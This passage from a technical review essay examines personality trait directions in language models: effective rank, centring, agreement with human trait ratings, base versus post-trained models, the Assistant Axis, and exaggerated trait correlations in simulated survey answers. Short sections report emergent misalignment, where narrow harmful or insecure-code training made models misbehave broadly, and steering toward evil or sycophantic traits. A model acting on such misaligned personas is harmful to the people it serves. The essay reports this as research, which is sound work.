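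The contrast between an unusual role and a neutral assistant also cannot fully explain the two dominant components in the 385-scale study, because the model plays a character on both sides of the study's contrast. Distance from the model's ordinary behaviour could still contribute, since a cruel character may be further from it than a kind one.

Llama's larger numbers fit the suggestion that overlap weakens in bigger models, but the number of components needed for roles also differs between Gemma and Qwen, which are similar in size. Measuring the same traits in models of several sizes from one family would give a cleaner comparison.

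Directions at right angles are a lenient baseline because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Differences between arbitrary groups of answers might therefore also be concentrated in a few components. One could test this by shuffling the trait labels among the answers, rebuilding all the directions and measuring their effective rank. Only concentration beyond that found with shuffled labels would be specific to personality.

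### Centring and the order of the poles

Effective rank also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average direction and which end of each trait they call positive. We can calculate both effects from the cosines that Bhandari and colleagues publish for one of their models, which they do not name.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
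| Agreeableness | 1 | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1 | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | 1 | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | 1 | −0.479 |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 | 1 |

Bhandari and colleagues do not state whether they centred their directions. If all five directions have length one, three components calculated from these cosines explain about 93% of the variance with centring and about 87% without it. The published range is 93–96%, which suggests that they did centre. With centring, the three components explain roughly 50%, 27% and 16% of the variance, which is also close to the shares published for Qwen-14B.

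Renaming neuroticism as emotional stability, its opposite, changes nothing in the model, but it reverses that trait's direction and makes all ten cosines between different traits positive. The length of the average of the five directions grows from 0.46 to 0.72, so centring removes 51% of the total squared length instead of 21%. The share of the first three components falls from 93% to about 90%, and the effective rank rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Without centring, the effective rank is 2.9 under either name.

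The right procedure depends on the purpose. Centring suits the role vectors of Lu and colleagues, which are plain averages of activations. Trait directions are already differences, and centring them can remove the shared component that a researcher wants to measure.

In the 385-scale set, centring makes almost no difference because the average vector is only 6.8% as long as a typical direction. The traits could still have a lot in common, since hundreds of scales with poles in arbitrary order will largely cancel when averaged. If every scale pointed towards its more likeable pole, the average could be much longer, and centring would then remove more of the variance.

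*Centring* can also refer to a different operation. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each coordinate's average across inputs from subtracting each input's average across coordinates. The second turns a cosine into a Pearson correlation, which Geng and colleagues used to compare their directions. In their data the cosine and the correlation are practically identical, so the choice between them does not affect their results.

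Ignoring signs is one way to avoid the problem of arbitrary poles. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measures the diversity of a set of persona vectors as the average of 1 − |cosine|, which treats opposite directions as the same. For the Big Five directions above, this gives 0.61. A signed average would be misleading because the ten cosines average 0.01, although their average absolute value is 0.39. The paper also calculates effective rank from the singular values of the matrix of persona vectors. Reversing a vector leaves these values unchanged if the matrix is not centred.

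Centring can also hide a change in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured Qwen3's activations while it played different personas, before and after training on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. After training, the centred persona vectors had a lower participation ratio, especially near the final layer. A shift of every persona by the same amount in a malicious direction would not have affected the ratio, so researchers looking for such a shift have to measure the average vector.

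### The case that traits are orthogonal

*PERSONA* extracts ten vectors, one for each pole of the Big Five dimensions, and calls them "approximately orthogonal", or nearly independent. As expected, opposite poles, such as calm and nervous, have strongly negative cosines. But several pairs from different Big Five dimensions also overlap heavily.

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
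| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

*PERSONA* attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text, for instance that calm people are reliable. It also reports pairs with little overlap, such as inventive with nervous or careless, and supports its claim of independence with steering tests. Whether "approximately orthogonal" is a fair description depends on how the vectors are used. A cosine of 0.2 may be acceptable for adjusting two traits separately, because only a fifth of each push carries over to the other trait. Many cosines of that size matter more when counting dimensions, because the overlaps accumulate.

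A formula connects the two views. For N directions of equal length, without centring,

effective rank = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average squared cosine)

The five directions of Bhandari and colleagues have an average squared cosine of 0.18, so their effective rank is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.18), or 2.9. Positive and negative cosines cannot cancel because the formula squares them. The formula also multiplies the average squared cosine by N − 1, where N is the number of directions, so the same overlap reduces the effective rank by a larger proportion when there are more directions. Two traits with a cosine of 0.2 have an effective rank of 1.92. If 385 traits had cosines of 0.2 or −0.2 with one another, their effective rank would be about 24.

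A few large cosines can also make a set of directions low-rank, even if most pairs are orthogonal. Suppose 100 directions fall into five groups of 20, with a cosine of 0.9 between members of the same group and 0 between members of different groups. About 81% of the pairs are orthogonal, but the effective rank is only 6.1 because each group behaves almost like a single direction. A researcher who picked two traits at random would usually conclude that traits are orthogonal, even though the whole set is low-rank.

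An average cosine can hide overlap between directions because positive and negative values cancel. In the measurements of Geng and colleagues, the average over all 73,920 pairs of directions is 0.003. However, if the directions have similar lengths, the participation ratio of 5.16 implies a root mean square cosine of about 0.44, so typical pairs overlap substantially.

If the ten vectors in *PERSONA* are equally long, the four cosines in the table reduce their maximum effective rank from 10 to about 7.3. The negative cosines between opposite poles lower it further. The directions are therefore not independent, which is compatible with the overlap that Bhandari and colleagues found.

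The two sets agree on some pairs of traits and differ on others. Both link anxiety to a lack of conscientiousness, with a cosine of 0.601 between nervous and careless in *PERSONA* and −0.411 between neuroticism and conscientiousness in the table from Bhandari and colleagues. But outgoing and careless have a large cosine in *PERSONA*, whereas extraversion and conscientiousness are almost at right angles in the table. The two studies used different texts and combined layers differently, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the methods cause the disagreement.

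*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that personality traits occupy orthogonal subspaces. The experiment cannot establish this, because the training procedure imposes orthogonality. Wang trained an encoder on top of Qwen2.5-0.5B to predict Big Five scores for fictional characters, using another language model's scores as the correct answers. One term in the training objective penalised any overlap between the five sets of weights that produce the scores. Orthogonal weights therefore show that training worked, but give no information about how the original model arranges its traits.

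Even orthogonal weights would not guarantee that the trait scores are independent. Suppose one score is the first coordinate of an activation and another is the second. Their weights are orthogonal, but if the activations for three characters are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the scores are perfectly correlated.

Wang gives no cosines between trait directions. The main geometric evidence is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 character embeddings. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Characters with similar openness scores lie close together on this map. But t-SNE does not preserve angles, and the map is coloured only by openness, so it cannot show how openness relates to the other four traits.

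All of this evidence is consistent with a shared subspace. The direct measurements all show that some traits overlap strongly and others little, and that the combined overlap leaves a few dimensions dominant. They don't support the idea that each trait is merely a mixture of two or three factors.

### What the leading components leave out

The percentages so far describe only differences between traits or characters, so they don't show that a model's activations during a conversation occupy few dimensions. Lu and colleagues found that their components for roles accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 assistant responses from a dataset of chatbot conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variance reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

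A component that accounts for little of the trait directions' total squared length can still hold what distinguishes one trait from another. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.9, the component they share accounts for 95% of their combined squared length, and the component that separates them accounts for the other 5%. A summary that kept only the shared component would make the two traits indistinguishable.

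Geng and colleagues provide some evidence that the smaller components contain more than noise. After they removed the first component from every trait direction, the relations among the resulting vectors kept about four-fifths of their original agreement with human ratings. But this test removed only one of the two dominant components, and it provides little evidence about the smallest ones.

A component's variance in activation space is also a poor guide to its influence on behaviour, because later layers may respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Suppose one component has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 1, and a later layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 5. Their effects then have variances of 9 and 25, so the component with a tenth of the original variance has the larger effect.

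This matters for the method of Bhandari and colleagues, who project their trait directions onto the leading components before steering and treat what they discard as mostly noise. Their projected directions steer the model, so the leading components carry some of the trait. To test whether the discarded part also does, one could scale it up to the same length as the part they keep, add it to the residual stream on its own, and see whether the intended trait changes while the others stay the same.

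## Comparisons with human trait structure and with models before post-training

The dimensions that trait directions share could come from human text or from post-training, and a low effective rank is consistent with either. Dimensions from human text should match human trait ratings and exist before post-training, whereas dimensions from post-training should appear or grow at that stage. Researchers have tested these predictions by comparing trait directions with human ratings, and base models with their post-trained versions.

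### A matrix of human impressions

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz about fictional characters. Volunteers choose stories they know and rate the characters from 1 to 100 on scales such as cowardly to brave. The November 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. The researchers dropped scales for attributes such as age, hair colour and occupation, and scales with too few characters near either end. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters.

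The researchers averaged each character's ratings on each scale, typically over 26 people, and then calculated the correlation between every pair of scales across the characters. The resulting matrix is very stable. Matrices built from two random halves of the raters had a Mantel correlation of 0.998.

The model's matrix contains the correlations between the 385 trait directions from Qwen2.5-7B. Its Mantel correlation with the human matrix is 0.765, while shuffling the labels gave values within about 0.01 of zero. The two matrices agree most on scales with clear behavioural signs, such as empath to psychopath, and least on scales such as Coke to Pepsi, where people place most characters near the middle.

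Near-synonyms could inflate this result, because a model would match many human correlations just by encoding that "friendly" and "warm" mean almost the same thing. When Geng and colleagues removed every pair of traits from the same group of near-synonyms, the Mantel correlation was still 0.708, so most of the agreement is about traits that people distinguish.

The character names in the prompts are a bigger problem. The researchers chose the characters based on the same human ratings, so scales with strongly correlated ratings will tend to share characters, which could make their directions more similar.

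To measure this effect, Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 220 traits for which all three produced a usable direction.

| Prompt names | Mantel correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Character and trait | 0.775 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Trait only | 0.635 |

The variance shared with the human matrix, found by squaring these values, falls from 60% to 40% when the prompts omit character names. The 40% figure is the safer estimate because the human ratings had no influence on the prompts without names. The 220 traits probably include fewer moral ones than the full list, since Qwen often failed to produce enough answers for a harmful pole when it had no character to play.

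### What agreement between the matrices can hide

The Mantel correlation also depends on which pole of each scale is scored as positive. Suppose the correlations between likeable poles in people and the cosines between them in a model both average about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the variations around the average are unrelated in the two matrices. If every scale runs towards its likeable pole, the Mantel correlation is zero. If half the scales, chosen at random, run the other way, about half the entries change sign in both matrices. The Mantel correlation then rises to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.8, although the matrices still have in common only the division into likeable and unlikeable poles.

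The quiz scales don't list their poles in a consistent order, so part of the 0.765 could come from this kind of agreement. A single good-to-bad dimension in the model can't account for all of it, because the Mantel correlation was still 0.61 after Geng and colleagues removed the first principal component. But the second component also separates likeable traits from unlikeable ones. Recalculating the correlation with every scale pointing towards its likeable pole would show how much of the finer pattern the model reproduces.

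Agreement on only a few broad dimensions would still help explain low rank, because the question is where those dimensions come from. It would be weaker evidence that the model reproduces the detailed relations among hundreds of traits.

Geng and colleagues also tested the trait directions on text that Qwen had not written. They passed characters' lines from Wikiquote through the model and compared the activations with each direction. For 256 characters who had not appeared in the extraction prompts, the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the directions must respond to subtler features of dialogue.

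The failures involved characters whose speech gives a misleading impression. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion. The directions therefore seem to track how characters talk more than what they do. This fits the steering experiment in which a model sounded more forgiving while making less forgiving choices.

### Warmth and competence

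In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues analysed people's judgments of which trait words are similar. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The map had two main axes, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call these dimensions warmth and competence.

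Geng and colleagues find the same two dimensions in Qwen's trait directions. The first component, which explains more of the variance, separates knowledgeable from ignorant, precise from vague and diligent from lazy. The second separates warm from cold, kind from cruel and cheery from grumpy. Geng and colleagues identified these themes from the scales with the largest loadings. A stronger test would calculate the leading components of the human ratings and measure how well their loadings match Qwen's.

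Lu and colleagues' results are harder to fit to this scheme. The group used 240 traits in three models and also named its components by inspection. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it mixes warmth with self-control, running from diplomatic, supportive and conscientious to petty, bitter and impulsive. The second component in Qwen and Llama separates analytical from intuitive traits. The two research groups agree that a few dimensions dominate, but they don't clearly agree on which ones.

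Human personality ratings don't give a single correct number of dimensions either. Studies of impressions often emphasise two, whereas Big Five research finds five. Two strong dimensions in a model could therefore match human trait structure at a coarse level without reproducing the Big Five.

### Halo effects and word meanings

People who like someone tend to rate that person favourably on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Schimmack and Oishi (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, fitted a model to Big Five ratings from American and Japanese samples. The model had separate factors for traits, halo and the habit of agreeing with any statement. Halo strongly affected the American answers and distorted the comparison between the countries. After correction, the Japanese sample was more conscientious and extraverted than the American one, and less agreeable.

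The character quiz limits the halo effect from any single rater. Each volunteer rates only about 20 random combinations of character and scale, so the people who rate a character's kindness are mostly different from those who rate the character's intelligence. One person's fondness for Hermione Granger therefore cannot raise both averages by much, though both can still rise if most people like her. Splitting the raters into two halves would not reveal this shared halo effect, because it would affect both halves.

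Word meanings could also create correlations. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed that when people rate someone from memory, the correlations between ratings depend more on similarities in word meaning than on which behaviours occurred together. If so, personality traits are largely a product of language. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, dispute this conclusion because word meanings affect how people observe behaviour as well as how they recall it. For example, someone who sees a neighbour lend a ladder may think of the act as helpful while watching it. A link between ratings and word meanings therefore doesn't prove that memory distorted the ratings.

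The type of word may matter too. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, distinguish verbs that describe behaviour from adjectives that describe traits, and propose that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings of behaviour. The quiz scales mostly use adjectives, so on this account similarity of meaning would be especially likely to affect their ratings.

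Kindness and warmth should correlate because the concepts overlap, whether or not a rater's memory is biased, so similarity of meaning is not always an error to remove. Henry, Wood and colleagues (2024) use people's judgments of similarity in meaning as an independent measure of how much two personality variables overlap, and compare this measure with the correlations between the variables.

Language and fact are even harder to separate for fictional characters. Kindness and patience go together because writers combine them, and the writers probably share their readers' ideas about which traits belong together. Geng and colleagues therefore describe their matrix as a record of shared impressions, not of true dispositions.

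These objections weaken the claim that the model shares human psychology, but they hardly weaken the claim that its shared dimensions come from text. Text would contain halo effects and word associations along with any real patterns in behaviour, and a model that learned from it should reproduce them all.

### Human-like geometry in post-trained models but not in base models

Self-report questionnaires provide a different human reference. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to 114 questions. The questions form 16 subscales on topics including empathy, mood, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five.

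To find a direction for a subscale, Hsu and colleagues gave the model a prompt with one person's invented answers to all 114 questions. The answers for that subscale were set to the maximum in the high version and the minimum in the low version, and all other answers were random. The model then responded to 20 open-ended questions, such as how the person spends a weekend, for each of ten random backgrounds. The direction is the average activation for the high version minus the average for the low version.

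The researchers compared the cosines between these directions with the correlations in the students' answers. They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The match was strong only in the larger post-trained models.

| Model | Mantel correlation, base | Mantel correlation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B | −0.06 | 0.37 |

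Post-trained Qwen 7B reached 0.42. No base model exceeded 0.14, and post-trained models with 3 billion parameters or fewer were close to zero.

Part of the difference comes from choosing the layer after seeing the results. Hsu and colleagues used the layer with the best match in each model. When they instead used a layer about 60% of the way through every model, the match fell to 0.51 for post-trained Qwen 14B and 0.29 for Qwen 7B, and stayed the same for Llama 8B. These values are still well above those of the base models.

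Similar wording in the questions explains little of the match. Controlling for the similarity between question texts changed the Mantel correlation by less than 0.03 in every model. This control does not account for broader knowledge about people, such as the expectation that lonely people are less satisfied with life.

These values depend on the test as well as the model, so they are not an absolute measure of how human-like a model's geometry is. Geng and colleagues obtained 0.765 for the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Hsu and colleagues obtained 0.42 for the same model using different traits, prompts, languages and human data. A base model that scores close to zero in one test might score much higher in the other.

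A model's trait directions can occupy few dimensions even when the Mantel correlation is near zero. For example, sixteen directions could all lie in one plane but be arranged differently from the human traits. So the base models' trait directions may be low-rank even though their arrangement doesn't match the one in the students' answers.

### Nearly identical components in Gemma

Lu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result with Gemma 2 27B. They took answers that the post-trained model had given in the voices of many characters, passed them through the base model, calculated a vector for each character and ran principal component analysis again. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model.

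They also report cosines above 0.99 between the base and post-trained vectors for each character, but these are weaker evidence than the components. The vectors are plain averages of activations, so they all include a large part common to any text. Suppose this common part has length 10 and the part specific to a character has length 1, at right angles to it. Even if the specific parts in the two models were at right angles to each other, the cosine would be 100/101, or about 0.99. The components avoid this problem because centring removes the common part first.

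The cosines between components suggest that post-training barely changed the main differences between characters, but they come from a single model family and don't involve any human data.

### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is that Hsu and colleagues had each model write its own answers. No judge checked that the answers expressed the trait. A base model that receives a list of questionnaire answers might continue with another questionnaire item instead of writing as the person who gave them. Its activations would then contain little information about the trait, even if the model represents the trait well in other contexts.

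Lu and colleagues avoided this problem because both versions of Gemma processed the same answers. However, those answers may carry habits from post-training. If the post-trained model writes every unusual character in a theatrical tone, the base model's activations will reflect that tone for all of them. The tone could then become a leading component in both models, even though it entered the text through post-training. Having both models process ordinary human writing would be a fairer test.

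Noise may also lower the match in some models. Each Big Five trait in the questionnaire prompts depends on only two of the 114 answers, so the signal for each trait is faint among many random answers. The reliability of a direction is roughly the share of its squared length that a repeat of the experiment would reproduce. A correction that Hsu and colleagues apply elsewhere implies a reliability of about 0.6 for post-trained Qwen 14B, but only about 0.1 for post-trained Qwen 3B.

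The damage depends on how the noise is spread. Suppose the true cosines between directions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each direction has a reliability of 0.2. The signal in the measured cosines then has a standard deviation of only 0.06. If the noise were spread evenly over the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen 14B, the measured cosines would still correlate at about 0.97 with the true ones. If the directions and the noise all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the correlation would fall to about 0.5. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the second case may be closer to reality.

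Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a design between these two. Base models wrote the text, but a judge kept only coherent answers that expressed the intended trait. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, the researchers could extract trait directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from these early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model. In Apertus-8B, which had different training data, they found usable directions at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through.

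For the evil trait, the researchers extracted directions from character descriptions, dialogues and short narratives. Directions from each format raised evil behaviour in the other formats, although one effect was too small to be statistically reliable. Base models have usable trait directions, which can be found using text that expresses the trait.

| | Text | Judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
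| Hsu and colleagues | Each model's own | No | Students' answers | Match only in larger post-trained models |
| Lu and colleagues | The post-trained model's, for both | Yes | Components in the two versions | Cosines of 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | The base model's own | Yes | Steering of the post-trained model | Base directions remain effective |

The earliest directions could still steer the post-trained model, even though their cosine with those at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The angles between traits could therefore have changed considerably even though steering worked. The experiment also covered only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), which is too few for a useful comparison with human trait structure.

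The directions for evil and impolite moved along similar paths during pretraining, which hints that they share a component. Measuring the cosines between many trait directions at each checkpoint would show whether broad shared dimensions form before specific differences.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' experiments are also relevant to the idea that post-training sets one character apart. In all three of their post-trained models, the first component of the character vectors separates roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant from roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan. The roles' positions along this component correlate above 0.92 across models.

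The researchers then located the model's default character, the helpful assistant, by averaging the model's activations when it had no instructions or was told only to respond as itself. The assistant was extreme mainly on the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from one end of that component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

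To measure this dimension directly, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average vector of the fully played characters

At the middle layer of each model, the difference of averages had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component. A cosine of 0.71 means that about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the two overlap strongly but are not interchangeable. The researchers recommend using the difference of averages for other models, because the first component might not separate the assistant from other characters in every model.

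The choice of characters probably affects the first component as well. The list of 275 roles contains many ghosts, swarms and mythical creatures, which differ from ordinary professionals and so add to the variance along this dimension. A list of mostly professions could have a different leading component.

Two results suggest that the axis predates post-training. When base Gemma processed the post-trained model's answers, the default assistant was again at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from their post-trained versions, while the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

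Steering the base models towards the assistant end produced more self-descriptions by therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer by people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The self-descriptions became more agreeable in both models. Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open. The base models wrote these completions, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the post-trained models' answers.

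This is good evidence that the direction was already associated with a group of helpful human traits in the base models, but it isn't evidence that the direction was the strongest dimension among characters before post-training, because the researchers took it from the post-trained models. They think post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

The dimension therefore existed before post-training, though post-training may have strengthened it. One could test this by passing the same human-written text through the base and post-trained models and comparing the variance along the dimension. If the variance is larger in the post-trained model, post-training increased the overlap between traits.

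The Assistant Axis may also be related to the supposed competence dimension in Qwen. Geng and colleagues labelled their first component competence, and precise, knowledgeable and diligent have some of the largest loadings on it. The default assistant also has these traits, so the component could partly measure resemblance to the assistant. Computing the Assistant Axis in Qwen2.5-7B and taking its cosine with the component would show how far the two coincide. If the cosine were also high in the base model, that would suggest that post-training drew on an existing human idea of a competent person.

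### Selecting a character or reorganising traits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as selecting and refining one of the many characters that the model already simulates. On this account, the shared dimensions come mainly from pretraining, and post-training determines where the default character lies along them. This could explain how the dimensions can originate early while the assistant still has a special position.

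Marks and colleagues support this with evidence that models reuse their earlier representations. In one example, training GPT-4o on narrow harmful tasks made it misbehave more widely. Researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Other work breaks the direction for evil into smaller features for insults, manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active on ordinary text about those subjects.

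Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may be one-sided, because researchers could find it easier to recognise representations that come from human text than new ones that form during post-training. Researchers would then overestimate how often reuse occurs. The Assistant Axis is also part of the evidence for the persona selection model, so it can't independently confirm that model.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that post-training could instead reorganise trait representations that already exist in the base model. Post-training data contain many signals about what people prefer and about staying in character, and learning from these could make the trait directions happen to match human trait structure. The researchers call this incidental trait alignment and say they have not tested it. However, separate predictors fitted to the activations recovered human-like correlations between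 subscales in both base and post-trained models, which is evidence that the base models contain the relevant information.

In both accounts, base models represent traits. The accounts differ on whether post-training changes the angles between the trait directions. If post-training mainly selects a character, the angles should stay about the same when the base and post-trained models process the same text. If it reorganises the traits, the human-like pattern should be much weaker in the base model, even on the same text.

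The similar components in Gemma are evidence for selection, but they cover only the largest differences between characters and come from text written by the post-trained model. A more direct test would extend Geng and colleagues' experiment by running the answers they kept, and a set of human-written dialogues, through the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, then comparing all the resulting trait directions with the same human ratings. If the base model's Mantel correlation were close to the post-trained model's on both kinds of text, the human-like geometry would almost certainly come from pretraining. If the correlations were close only on the post-trained model's answers, that would suggest that much of the structure came from how those answers were written.

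## Questionnaire experiments in which models exaggerate correlations between traits

The comparisons with human data so far tested whether traits that are close together in people are also close together in a model. Questionnaire experiments also measure how strongly traits are correlated, and they usually find stronger correlations in large language models than in people.

The term "structural amplification" comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used data from 816 people in China. These people had answered 20 Big Five questions and nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and self-compassion. For each person, the researchers gave a model the 20 Big Five answers and asked it to fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person. They then compared the correlations between scales in the model's answers with those in the real answers.

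For Gemini 2.5, the regression line had a slope of 1.42 and explained 92% of the variance in the model's correlations. A difference of 0.30 between two human correlations therefore corresponded to a difference of about 0.43 in the model. Many of these correlations link a Big Five score that the researchers supplied to an answer that the model produced. The slope was still 1.41 among the nine predicted questionnaires alone, which suggests that the exaggeration did not arise just because the model relied too heavily on the supplied scores.

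The researchers tested twelve versions of seven models, and every slope was above 1. A baseline that used only the similarity in wording between questions had a slope of 0.99 and a much weaker fit, so similar wording doesn't explain the effect. Shuffling the order of the Big Five questions gave Gemini a slope of 1.41, and asking the new questions one at a time gave 1.42. The researchers also shuffled the model's correlations 1,000 times, and no shuffled version matched the human pattern nearly as well. This shows that the match isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't test whether the slope is above 1.

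Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which often included a short description of the person, for example as sensitive and prone to worry. When Liu and colleagues gave models this description instead of the 20 answers, the slope fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.33 for Gemini and from 1.62 to 1.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The description alone was therefore enough to produce most of the exaggeration.

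The models' written reasoning also relied more on broad traits than on individual questions. Other models read the reasoning and recorded which Big Five answers each prediction used. These records correlated at 0.98 with the weights in a regression fitted to the human data when added up by trait, but at only 0.21 when compared question by question. This pattern resembles what a model would produce if it represented people by a few common factors, although the written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network.

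### The noise-filtering explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the stronger correlations to models making fewer random errors than people do. Fewer errors would bring the models' correlations closer to those between people's true traits.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that doesn't come from random error. The researchers estimated it with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in a scale agree with each other. It averaged 0.75 for people and 0.87 for models. The standard formula for the effect of error is

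observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

If both scales have a reliability of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.30. Dividing the human correlations by 0.75 removes this effect and lowers the model's slope from 1.42 to about 1.07 (1.42 × 0.75). Liu and colleagues made this correction scale by scale and found that the slopes for all the language models clustered around 1.0, close to this rough estimate.

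However, they corrected only the human correlations. The models' reliability is also below 1, and correcting both sets of correlations gives 1.42 × 0.75 / 0.87, or about 1.22. An increase in reliability from 0.75 to 0.87 would strengthen correlations by a factor of only 1.16, less than half of the exaggeration. This calculation is approximate because it uses average reliabilities.

The right correction depends on the question. Correcting only the human correlations for unreliability shows that the models' raw correlations are about as strong as the estimated correlations between people's true traits. But the proposed cause of the exaggeration is that models make fewer errors than people, and testing that requires comparing the reliability of the two.

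Alpha is also an imperfect measure of error in a model's answers. A model that based its answers to every question in a scale on one overall impression would have a high alpha, even if it ignored real differences between the questions. High consistency could therefore be a sign of the exaggeration rather than its cause.

As further evidence, Liu and colleagues removed people who had answered quickly, and correlations among the remaining 309 were 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample. That is a small change compared with 1.42, though rushing is only one source of error. They also added random noise to predictions, and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the noise increased. But these predictions came from a linear regression, not a language model, and random noise weakens correlations regardless of what made them strong.

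### Why a regression exaggerates too

The regression's slope of 1.55 suggests another explanation. A regression predicts the average score of people with the same Big Five answers and leaves out everything else about them. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.5 with an anxiety scale, and the best prediction from all the Big Five answers correlates at 0.7 with that scale. The predicted anxiety scores correlate with neuroticism at 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, which is 1.43 times the real correlation.

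The part left out includes both careless answers and real differences between people. For example, a recent bereavement might make a usually calm person anxious. A language model given only someone's Big Five answers also lacks this information, and if it gives the typical answer for that profile, its correlations will be too strong. Correcting the human data for reliability removes the effect of random errors but not of these real differences.

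Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, those with steeper slopes also predicted individual people better (R² = 0.95). The researchers take this as evidence that amplification helps the models predict. But irrelevant variation in a model's answers would lower both its slope and its accuracy, so models that differed only in the amount of such variation would show the same relationship.

### Stronger correlations from noisier answers

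Asking simulated respondents the same question twice can separate random error from missing differences between people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) did this with political opinions in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys, and had the models answer as those respondents.

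In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratio, so stronger models don't necessarily exaggerate less. Correlations between questions on the same subject, which are already high in people, were only 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong. This fits the one-factor model's prediction that strong correlations grow proportionally less.

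In one of the surveys, the same people answered again after ten days, which gives a human standard for consistency. The table shows Qwen's results on this survey after the overall distribution of its answers was adjusted to match people's. In both columns, 1 is the human level.

| What the model received or did | Consistency | Correlations across subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.62 | 1.54 |
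| Profile, with more random answers | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| Profile, with less random answers | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| Profile plus lasting personal views, with less random answers | 0.96 | 1.17 |

Given only a profile, Qwen answered less consistently than people, but its correlations between traits were still about 1.5 times as strong as theirs, so lower noise cannot explain the exaggeration. When Bang and colleagues made the answers about as consistent as people's, the correlations rose to almost twice the human level. More random answers weakened the correlations, but only by making each simulated person unreliable.

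In the last row, the researchers also gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some views that differed from their party's usual position. They drew these at random but kept them fixed for that person. The correlations fell close to the human level. Adding independent views would weaken correlations whatever their cause, so this result is better evidence of how to reduce the exaggeration than of why it occurs. The first row is better evidence against noise filtering, though it concerns political opinions and much shorter descriptions than the Big Five answers.

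### Typical answers and exaggerated attributes

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents by 31 attributes each, including 21 personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions for each person. The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with a regression's estimate of the average answer for people with the same attributes, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual people's answers. The models were mostly giving the typical answer for a profile.

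The table splits the variance of the answers into the part that the attributes predict and the rest, scaled so that the total variance of people's answers is 1.

| | Predicted by attributes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 |
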